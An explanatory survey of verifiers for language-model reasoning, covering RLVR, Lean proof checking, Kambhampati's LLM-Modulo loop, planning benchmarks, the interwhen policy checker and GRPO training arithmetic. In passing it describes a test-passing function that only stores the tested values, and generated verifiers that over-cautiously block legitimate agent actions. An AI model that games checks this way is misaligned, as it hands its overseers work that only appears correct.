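# Is a universal verifier possible? Where the correctness signal for language-model reasoning comes from outside formal domains

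## What a verifier is and why reasoning models depend on one

A verifier is any procedure that takes a problem and a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is correct. Verifiers became central to artificial intelligence research in late 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI released o1 and DeepSeek released R1. Both are "reasoning models", which are large language models (programs that produce text one fragment at a time) that write out a long stretch of working before they answer. They did far better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, and much of the gain came from a training method that uses a program to check the model's answers and makes correct ones more likely. This method needs a verifier, which is available for mathematics, code and puzzles but not for most of what people write and decide at work.

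### A Sudoku grid and its checker

A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with a few digits already in place. The solver has to fill in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Solving a hard puzzle means trying and abandoning many candidates. Checking a finished grid takes one small test for each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, plus a quick check that the original digits are unchanged. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses Sudoku as a prime example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve.

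If a language model fills in the grid, the model is the generator and the program that runs the 27 tests is the verifier. Together they form a generate-test loop, in which the model proposes a grid, the program accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again after a rejection. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and complete if it never rejects a right one. The Sudoku program is both. Without the nine box tests, it would accept some grids that break the rules. Each of those is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If the program instead compared each grid with one stored solution, and a badly made puzzle had two, it would still be sound but would reject the other correct grid.

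That last failure is common. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that fails to recognise "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer.

The false-positive rate depends on the generator as well as on the checker. Without its box tests, the Sudoku program would still reject almost any randomly filled grid, but it would accept every grid from a generator that had learned to get rows and columns right and ignore boxes. Completeness also has a second meaning, which applies to the loop as a whole. *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes loops of this kind for planning problems. It attributes their soundness to the external checkers and says their completeness depends on whether the language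 model can generate the right candidates. Even with a flawless checker, a Sudoku loop will return nothing if the model never proposes the solution.

Sudoku and Blocksworld are formal domains, meaning their rules are precise enough for a program to decide whether an answer is correct. In Blocksworld, a standard test in planning research, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A program can check a proposed plan by confirming that each move is legal and that the final stacks match the goal.

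### Choosing among answers, and training on them

At answer time, the model produces several candidate answers to a question, and a verifier picks one or rejects them all. Some verifiers look only at the final answer, and others score each step of the working. Where no verifier exists, a popular substitute is to take the most frequent answer. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) point out in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* that this vote has no theoretical guarantee, because it relies on the model's errors scattering around the right answer. If the model leans towards one particular mistake, the vote selects that mistake. With a sound verifier, the worst outcome is no answer.

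In training, the verifier's judgements change the model itself. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that training samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the model's parameters towards the correct answers, and repeats this with the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. The verifier is no longer needed after training, and R1 answers its users without one.

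Once the verifier is removed after training, nothing guarantees that the model's answers are correct. Training does improve its guesses, sometimes by a lot. Kambhampati and colleagues found that R1 produced correct plans for 582 of 600 Blocksworld problems, compared with 376 for the best ordinary language model they tested. But nothing in R1's output marks the other 18 plans as wrong, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to run a verifier on the model's answers.

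Checkers often depend on an answer key. Kim's blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* separates problems that carry their own check, such as a programming task that comes with test cases, from problems that a program can check only with privileged information. Competition mathematics is in the second group. Even when the answer is a single number, which a program can mark instantly with the key, a program without the key has to solve the problem. A lab has keys for its training questions, but a user with a new question has none. Training on such questions therefore helps that user only if the skill carries over to questions without keys.

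### Correctness and preference

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Reinforcement learning means training a system by rewarding what it does. Lambert was on the team that coined the term RLVR in a 2024 paper on a model called Tülu 3. He recalls that they first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards, but dropped the phrase because a programming task can have many right solutions, and a test can still tell whether a given program works. His mathematical example asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes out its additions and puts 77 in a box at the end. A few lines of code extract the boxed number, compare it with the answer key and return a reward of 1 if it matches or 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call this an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer, not on how the model reached it.

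The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the chosen answers higher scores. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. In one of their examples, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned that political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record whether that was for the name, the caution or the fuller sentence.

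The standard reward model learns only from differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would fit the annotators' choices equally well, so no particular score means "correct". The model can rank two wrong answers as readily as two right ones. Liu and colleagues also describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and inconsistent between annotators.

RLHF's advantage is that it works on any task about which people have opinions. Lambert's example is explaining opportunity cost to a beginner, where clarity and helpfulness matter and there is no answer key. Developers of reasoning models still use RLHF heavily alongside RLVR.

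The word "verifier" covers very different methods. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four in a single set of experiments. One requires an exact match with a reference answer, one tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, and one runs a program against test cases. The fourth is a small language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the proposed answer, and outputs YES or NO. All four are called verifiers, whether they compute rewards in training or mark answers in an evaluation, but the grounds for considering them sound differ greatly.

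### A proof, a program and a memo

The best checkers are in formal mathematics. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and writes a proof of it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) gives a small example about whole numbers: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof first combines the two assumptions to get a ≤ c, then uses the fact that a ≤ c implies a ≤ c + 1. People usually write such proofs with "tactics", commands that build the argument for them. Lean turns the result into one fully explicit object, the proof term, and a small component called the kernel checks that term against a fixed set of logical rules. According to the Lean manual, a bug in a tactic cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

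All the trust therefore rests on one small program, the kernel, which is sound only if its own code is correct. The July release notes for Lean (2026) describe a fix for a bug in which a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem, true or false.

*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) stresses that the kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses the claim its writer had in mind, or whether the statement is worth proving. Someone still has to read the statement to judge both. If a person mistranslates a conjecture into Lean and a model proves the mistranslation, the kernel accepts the proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration that used Lean, calls such a proof mathematically meaningless.

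Verification is less reliable for programs. In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number (each number in the sequence is the sum of the two before it). The verifier tests whether the function returns 0 for position 0, 1 for position 1, and 55 for position 10, and a function that passes all three tests earns the full reward. But a function that only stores those three values would also pass, though it would be useless for any other input. Tests check a program's behaviour on only a few inputs, so they are not strictly sound. More and better tests lower the false-positive rate, and for ordinary code that is often good enough to train on.

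A manager might ask a language model for a two-page memo on whether the firm should open a second warehouse. A program can check the memo's length, add up the columns and compare the figures with the accounts. The memo can pass all these checks and still recommend the wrong decision or omit an important fact, such as a supplier's contract ending in March. There is no answer key, and two competent directors may disagree about which draft is better. If the firm opens the warehouse, it will have some evidence after a few years, but it still won't know what would have happened without the warehouse.

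Kambhampati and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on planning, describe essay writing as a task that rests on tacit knowledge and for which there is "little possibility of a verifier". This makes it hard, they argue, to evaluate claims that models improve their own essays through self-criticism, because there is no independent way to measure the improvement. Another obstacle, Wei observes, is that checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

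Existing RLVR training covers mathematics and code, with rewards from string matching or test cases, and Ma, Liu and colleagues ask in *General-Reasoner* how to extend it to every domain. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Eshwar Reddy M (2026) calls the lack of verifiers elsewhere the "verification gap" and argues that it is now the binding constraint on the whole field. That is a strong claim from a single-author preprint, but the observation behind it has more support. Kambhampati and colleagues also noted in 2025 that most documented advances of reasoning models were on tasks with formal verifiers, and Wei has proposed a "verifier's law" that ties ease of training to ease of checking. For the memo, the candidates to do the kernel's job are the people who might write down what a good memo contains, another language model that reads it, and the events that follow when the firm acts on it.

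### What "universal verifier" can mean

People who ask whether a universal verifier is possible are often asking different questions.

**A universal decision procedure** would settle every question put to it. Logic rules this out even inside formal domains. Kambhampati and colleagues mention a textbook case: whether a theorem follows from a given set of statements in first-order logic (the ordinary logic of "all" and "some") is only semi-decidable. A program can eventually confirm every theorem that does follow, but it will run forever on some that don't. Lean's kernel avoids this problem because it receives a complete proof and only has to check the steps, not determine whether the theorem is true without one. The impossibility result has little bearing on the memo, because nobody has stated the memo's question formally.

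**A universal judge** would be one trained model whose judgements are good enough everywhere. It would have no proof of soundness, so it would have to be assessed by its measured error rates. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025) uses the term "universal verifier" for OmniVerifier-7B, a trained model that checks visual outcomes such as generated images, so "universal" there covers only visual tasks. Press reports have used the same phrase for an OpenAI method in which one language model grades another's answers. How accurate a judge must be depends on its use. A judge that is wrong one time in twenty may be fine for choosing among four drafts, but it is riskier in training, because training raises the probability of whatever the judge accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

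**A universal method for making checkers** would produce a new verifier for each task instead of one that covers everything. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) is a working, small-scale attempt. A language model writes, criticises and refines sets of executable checks for a task, and the system keeps the set with the best F1 score, which falls when a checker accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. The tests covered competition mathematics, programming problems and multi-step function calls. But computing an F1 score requires knowing which answers were right, and the experiments deliberately used benchmarks that already had a hidden or externally executed evaluation. To make a checker for warehouse memos this way, someone would first have to supply a set of reliably marked memos.

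## Kambhampati's account of where the signal comes from

Subbarao Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies automated planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. When language models arrived, planning researchers already had planners, which find plans, and validators, which step through a finished plan to check whether it works. Kambhampati could therefore test a model's plans without relying on human judgment.

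Kambhampati begins his account of reasoning models by asking what does the testing in a system that generates and tests candidates, and with what guarantees. In a 2025 essay, he and his colleagues list the testers that people have tried: the language model itself, a model trained to verify, and an external program with full or partial guarantees. He holds that only a sound external program can guarantee correctness.

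### The case against self-checking

The usual argument for letting a model check its own work comes from complexity theory. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with Sudoku, so a model that cannot reliably solve a problem might still recognise a good solution.

Kambhampati and colleagues rejected this argument in their 2024 position paper because it assumes that the model runs some procedure that takes more steps on harder tasks. They held that language models do something closer to "approximate retrieval", meaning that they produce text resembling what they saw in training. If so, a model handles a request to check a plan like any other prompt. How well it checks depends on whether its training data included corrections of similar mistakes as well as correct answers, not on whether checking takes fewer steps than solving.

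Kambhampati and his colleagues' main evidence that language models retrieve plans was Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of the block-stacking test Blocksworld. The problems are the same, but the actions and conditions have misleading names such as "succumb" and "pain". The names make no difference to a classical planner. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems and 1 of the 600 disguised ones.

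They also found that in some published demonstrations of self-verification, a simulator or a call to the operating system did the real checking. They further concluded that a model that cannot criticise its own plans cannot improve itself by writing plans, correcting them and learning from the results, unless something else does the correcting.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Their alternative is a framework called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model works with a set of external critics. The name refers loosely to "SAT modulo theories", a technique in which a general logic solver works with specialised ones.

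Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris and the package has to reach London. The model writes a candidate plan in which the truck drives to London and then unloads the package. If a critic needs the plan in a different format, the model translates it. For problems in the standard planning language, PDDL, the main critic can be VAL, a validator that checks the actions in order. It finds that the unloading step fails because the package was never loaded onto the truck.

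The critic's feedback can be as brief as "no, try again", or it can name one error or every error. Some critics can also suggest a repair. A controller combines the feedback into a new prompt, and the model writes another candidate, perhaps loading the package first this time. The loop ends when all the critics that check correctness accept the plan, or when the system reaches its limit on attempts.

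Kambhampati calls these correctness critics "hard" critics. "Soft" critics judge style or a user's preferences, for example, and a language model may serve as one because the guarantee does not depend on soft critics.

People take part at two points. For each domain, an expert approves a description of the available actions and their effects, which a language model can help to draft. For each problem, the user fills in missing details. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting because it would take too much of their time, and because someone who knows the right plan can steer a model towards it without noticing. This is called the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

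The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the domain description is. If the expert forgot that trucks need fuel, VAL would approve a plan in which the truck runs out of fuel halfway. VAL applies the rules reliably, but the knowledge of what counts as a working plan comes from whoever wrote or approved those rules.

With feedback from VAL, language models reached 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% on Logistics, a domain of trucks and packages like the example above. They reached only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld, because they rarely proposed a plausible plan for VAL to accept.

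A problem already written in PDDL can go straight to a planner, and Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve. They argue for using the loop on problems that planners cannot easily express. One example is NASA mission planning, where human and automated critics each certify only that they found no problem in the part they check. They also built a travel-planning system with critics for the user's budget and for common-sense requirements such as a variety of attractions. The language model drew up the list of critics with light human supervision.

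### GPT-4 against a sound verifier

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared self-checking with external checking. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four domains: Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour.

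In one arrangement, GPT-4 proposed an answer and then checked it in response to a separate prompt. Any criticism was included in the prompt for the next attempt, along with the full history. In the other, a sound program did the checking. The researchers used an algebra library for Game of 24, a short script that checked every edge for graph colouring, and VAL for the plans. They then removed the feedback and resent GPT-4 the original prompt until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

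| Share of problems solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, says only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound verifier, same prompt up to 15 times | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
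| Sound verifier, same prompt up to 25 times | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Self-checking made the results worse in three domains and better in Blocksworld. GPT-4's error rates as a checker explain much of this difference. In a separate count of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop kept discarding good answers and moving on to worse ones. Its overall accuracy on colourings was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting everything, because 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong. In Blocksworld, it rejected only about 15% of correct plans, although it also accepted about 19% of incorrect ones.

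GPT-4's written criticism was unreliable too. When it explained what was wrong with a graph colouring, it often cited edges that weren't in the graph. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

Plain resampling preserved most of the gain from external checking. In graph colouring, it did at least as well as any form of feedback. It also uses far fewer tokens per attempt, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from making enough guesses and checking them with a sound verifier. Blocksworld is a partial exception. Naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while 25 independent attempts reached only 72%, so the content of the feedback seems to have mattered there.

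Resampling also has a limit. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. GPT-4 solved 16% of colouring problems on the first attempt, so if all the problems were equally hard, 15 attempts should have solved about 93% of them, but they solved only 40%. Either some problems were almost out of reach for GPT-4 or its guesses repeated each other, and a perfect verifier can't fix either.

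With 100 problems per domain, differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between 2% and 38% in graph colouring clearly isn't. The larger limitation is that all the results come from one 2023 model. They show that self-checking can fail badly even when checking is computationally easy, but not that every later model fails the same way.

### Compiling the verifier into the generator

R1 answers its users without a verifier, yet it plans far better than the models in these experiments. Kambhampati attributes this to a verifier used earlier. In a March 2025 Bluesky post, he described test-time scaling, post-training and distillation as "just compiling the verifier signal into the LLM at different phases".

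Compiling a program translates it in advance, so that the machine doesn't have to interpret it on every run. Something similar happens in post-training, the stage that includes RLVR. The verifier's judgements change the model's parameters, and the model later tends to give a correct answer on the first try. In distillation, a second model learns from outputs that a verifier has already accepted. Kambhampati and colleagues note that DeepSeek also used verifiers when it used R1 to help develop extra training data.

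The term fits test-time search less well. A verifier that chooses among candidate answers determines which one the user gets, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the search starts from scratch on the next question unless someone trains the model on the accepted answers.

Their essay calls this process "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". For example, when a model is trained to multiply numbers of a certain length, its accuracy falls quickly on longer numbers. But it may still occasionally be right on slightly longer ones, and a verifier can identify those correct answers. Training on them makes correct answers common at that length and occasional correct answers possible at the next. The model can then solve in one guess problems that used to take many guesses and a verifier. It still predicts one token at a time, but is more likely to predict the right ones. Kambhampati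 and colleagues relate this to a saying attributed to Marvin Minsky, that intelligence consists in shifting the test part of generate-and-test into the generate part.

This view also explains why the starting model matters. If none of the model's attempts is correct, the verifier has nothing to select and training gets no signal. On this view, "self-improvement" is a misleading name, since the verifier supplies the information about which attempts are right.

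The thesis describes the known training procedure well, but the word "retrieval" is more contentious. A rival explanation is that the same training teaches the model a general procedure, which it then carries out on new problems. Both accounts predict improvement on problems like those in training. They diverge on unfamiliar problems and much larger ones, where a general procedure should keep working and retrieval should break down. In July 2025, Kambhampati suggested in another post that "distributional distance", roughly how far a problem lies from the training data, is a better guide to these models' performance than computational complexity. Planning experiments can test both unfamiliarity and size. (What the intermediate tokens mean, another of his subjects, is a matter for the discussion of training.)

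### Planning scores from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro

PlanBench is a set of planning tests that Kambhampati's group built. Its standard Blocksworld problems involve three to five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The group's results from 2024 and early 2025 capture the arrival of reasoning models:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 213/600 | 0/600 | $0.65 |
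| o1-preview | 587/600 | 317/600 | $42.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 582/600 | 256/600 | $2.07 |

The scores on the disguised problems were more surprising, because ordinary language models had solved almost none of them. o1-preview, the early version of o1, cost about 65 times as much per problem as GPT-4o. R1 came fairly close to o1-preview's scores at a twentieth of the price.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) then tested o1-preview's limits in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. It solved about 24% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems, which needed at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote full plans for 54, all necessarily wrong. Fast Downward, a classical planner that guarantees its plans are correct, solved every standard test problem in about an eighth of a second.

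Putting o1-preview in a loop with a sound verifier raised its score on the larger Blocksworld problems from 24% to 98%, and raised the cost of running the set from $52 to $139. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a bad move can be irreversible, the score rose from 13% to 44%. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that reasoning models were much better generators than their predecessors but still needed a verifier. They also found that on a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini, a small ordinary model, did better in a loop with a verifier than o1-mini did alone, solving 97% of problems for $2.48 compared with 94% for $2.70.

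Language models have since moved well past these limits. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report results for models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model from Google. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the International Planning Competition, with up to 477 blocks in the Blocksworld problems. The language models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan they wrote.

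Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360. The strongest classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, R1 solved 157, and GPT-3.5 solved none. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, while GPT-5 fell to 152 and R1 to 93.

These results contradict the flat claim in the title of Kambhampati's 2024 position paper, that language models can't plan. His group had already qualified that claim for o1, which they described as an approximate reasoner, but Gemini 3.1 Pro performs much better than o1 did in their tests.

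The evidence for retrieval is weaker too. GPT-4's near-total failure on disguised problems was a central part of that argument, but disguising the problems reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's successes by less than 6%. Recognising the original domains doesn't seem to explain why the drop was so small. Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, identifying Sokoban, for example, by its grid and boxes. But its score fell by the same amount across those four domains (from 104 to 97) as across the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

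Size is also less of a barrier than it was for o1-preview. The newer models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps. The retrieval view is less plausible than it was in 2024, but a defender could still point to the uneven results. The language models did best in domains with repetitive action patterns, and in Rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 problems while the planner LAMA solved 34.

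The claim about compiling is harder to assess. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement probably came from its training for reasoning, as Kambhampati's thesis would predict. But they did not examine how the companies trained these models, and the thesis could accommodate almost any improvement, since one could suppose that training had compiled more of the verifier into the model. The thesis would be more informative if it predicted where the improvement should stop.

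The new scores don't change the point about guarantees. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and VAL separated the valid plans from the invalid ones. Corrêa and colleagues say that planning with a language model is not guaranteed to be sound. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips and orders of magnitude more energy.

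### Interwhen: checking during generation

Kambhampati has continued to work on verifiers. In July 2026 he gave an invited talk, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*, at a planning workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference (Kambhampati, 2026). He also co-wrote *interwhen* with eight others (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a project with Microsoft Research in India that checks a model's work partway through instead of at the end of the answer.

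The reason for moving it is that many AI systems now take actions as well as write text, and rejecting the final answer doesn't undo those actions. In Microsoft Research's *Introducing Interwhen* (2026), his co-author Amit Sharma gives the examples of sending an email and writing to a company database.

Interwhen starts with a written policy, such as the rulebook for customer-service staff. A language model turns each rule into a small program called a verifier. One rule in a retail test requires the refund for a cancelled order to go to the original payment method. Its verifier takes the order number, the payment source and the refund destination, and compares the source with the destination.

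While the main model works, the system periodically copies the process and prompts the copy to extract the values the verifiers need. If some are missing, the verifier returns "unknown" and the work continues. If the verifier finds a violation, the system discards what the model wrote after that point, inserts the feedback and lets the model resume. After five failed corrections, the system returns no solution. Most checks run in the background, but an action that would change a database has to wait for approval.

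Bhat and colleagues also analyse when such interruptions help. In their simplified model, each step of the work either complies with the policy or doesn't. Suppose a compliant process goes wrong with probability 0.02 at each step and recovers by itself with probability 0.08. In the long run it is compliant 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 80%, of the time. If a verifier catches 90% of violations, never raises a false alarm, and gives feedback that repairs half of what it catches, the chance of recovery at each step rises to 0.458 and long-run compliance to about 96%. (The numbers are illustrative, but the formula follows from their model.) Missed violations reduce the benefit without making the system worse. False alarms can make it worse if the feedback causes a compliant process to violate the policy, which is close to what happened when GPT-4 rejected its own correct colourings.

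The most striking result comes from 114 telecom support tasks, on which the average score of a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 rose from 32% to 88%. Verifiers made from the policy alone raised it only to 42%. Adding rules that the researchers derived from the agent's recurring failures raised it to 71%. The rest of the gain came from a small language model that read each request and listed the actions the agent should take.

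One of the added rules shows why the policy was not enough. The policy allowed agents to add at most 2 gigabytes of data to a customer's account, but the test required exactly 2. A verifier that enforced the written policy would have approved an answer that the test marked wrong. Someone had to study the failures to find out what the rule should have been.

The experiments also include a more recent, though narrow, comparison with a language model as the critic. On SpatialMap, a spatial reasoning test, Qwen3 scored 74.7% alone, 73.9% when a critic model reviewed its finished answers and sent back comments, and 84.7% with interwhen. Part of interwhen's advantage comes from timing. On maze problems, checking during reasoning gave 97.9%, compared with 88.8% when the same verifiers checked only final answers. The gains are smaller for stronger models on some tasks. For example, GPT-5.4 went from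 55.0% to 57.7% on a travel-booking test.

Bhat and colleagues describe the system as sound because it returns only answers that satisfy its verifiers. That depends on the system extracting the right values and on the verifiers matching the policy. In their tests, extraction errors affected 0.04% of the maze states and none of about 14,600 tool calls. In a stricter version, a language model writes a formal specification in Lean, a verifier, and a proof that the verifier meets the specification, so a person has to check only that the specification matches the policy. These verifiers scored 84% on the telecom tasks, close to the 88% from Python verifiers validated by hand.

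Vague rules are still a problem. One safety test includes a warning against using a tool "before obtaining the necessary information", without specifying what information is necessary. The generated verifiers tended to be too cautious and sometimes blocked actions the agent needed to finish a legitimate task. Bhat and colleagues cite "prioritize customer satisfaction" as another rule that is hard to check reliably. Someone has to decide which actions would satisfy it before a program can enforce it.

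## How a verifier trains a model, and the limits of that training

Training a model against a verifier has limits even if the verifier is never wrong. The same limits would apply to training with a perfect checker for warehouse memos, and most of them follow from the arithmetic of a single training step.

### One step of GRPO

The best-known training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train R1. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO scores each answer relative to the others.

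Say the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Researchers call the result the answer's advantage:

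- correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the six wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantages. A safeguard called clipping limits how far an update can move a token's probability, often to about 20% either way. Some versions also penalise the model for becoming too different from the original model. The updated model then answers a new batch of questions.

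Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when successes are rare. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Lambert points out that this gives extra weight to questions the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If the model answers a difficult question correctly even once, GRPO therefore strongly reinforces that answer.

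### When every answer is wrong

If all eight answers are wrong, the mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group. The model learns nothing from the eight verdicts, even though they are all accurate. The same happens when all eight answers are right, though less is lost.

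On hard problems, every attempt in a group usually fails. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight independent attempts all fail with probability 0.99^8, or about 92%. Groups of 64 would reduce that to 53% but take eight times as much compute. At a solve rate of 0.1%, all 64 attempts would still fail about 94% of the time.

Cai and colleagues' remedy is to add a teacher model. They sampled each problem up to 256 times to find the ones their model solved only after many attempts or not at all. They then trained the smaller model briefly on the teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, and continued training it with GRPO. Averaged over five models, three such rounds raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The new ideas came from the teacher's solutions, and the verifier could only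 reinforce them once the model had started to use them.

The dead zone arises partly because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If a method skips that step and gives each wrong answer −1, a group of eight wrong answers still makes the model less likely to repeat them. This signal is weak because it doesn't indicate which of the many other possible answers is right, but it can help.

### Does training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

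GRPO rewards only answers that the model already sometimes produces, so it might make the model's best existing answers more frequent without teaching it anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving trained models and their base models many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve a problem at all.

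The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened across several model families and on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

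Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. In a made-up case with two problems, the model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time before training. Afterwards, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average accuracy has risen from 11% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the old model would almost certainly have solved both, and the new one can solve only A.

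A base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that each model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern as mathematics. The base model also assigned high probability to the text that the trained model wrote, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

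With distillation, by contrast, a model that had learned from R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that a stronger teacher can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR remains bounded by the base model.

How much this means depends on what counts as being able to solve a problem. A language model gives nearly every possible text some small probability, so with enough attempts it would write almost any solution. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the boundary as what a model can solve at least once with unlimited resampling. Taken literally, that definition leaves training almost nothing to add to a model that only writes text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. That is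 reasonable, but it means that whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts are allowed. If training raised the chance of success on each attempt from one in a million to one in two, it would seem to have added a new ability when tested with 256 attempts, but only to have made an existing one more reliable when tested with ten million.

Several groups have disputed the conclusion. ProRL trained for much longer than usual and, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), found lasting growth in what the model could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both its working and its answer were correct, and RLVR came out ahead on that stricter measure. However, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) lists their paper among the work holding that RLVR amplifies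 skills the model already has.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means, attributing it to overtraining on problems the model can already solve. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, and this matches its true success rate. Its pass@256 on that problem, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is then 1 − (7/8)^256, which is within about 10^−15 of certainty. More training on the problem can't meaningfully raise that figure, but it can narrow the model's answers to a few favoured approaches, so that the model loses rare solutions to other problems.

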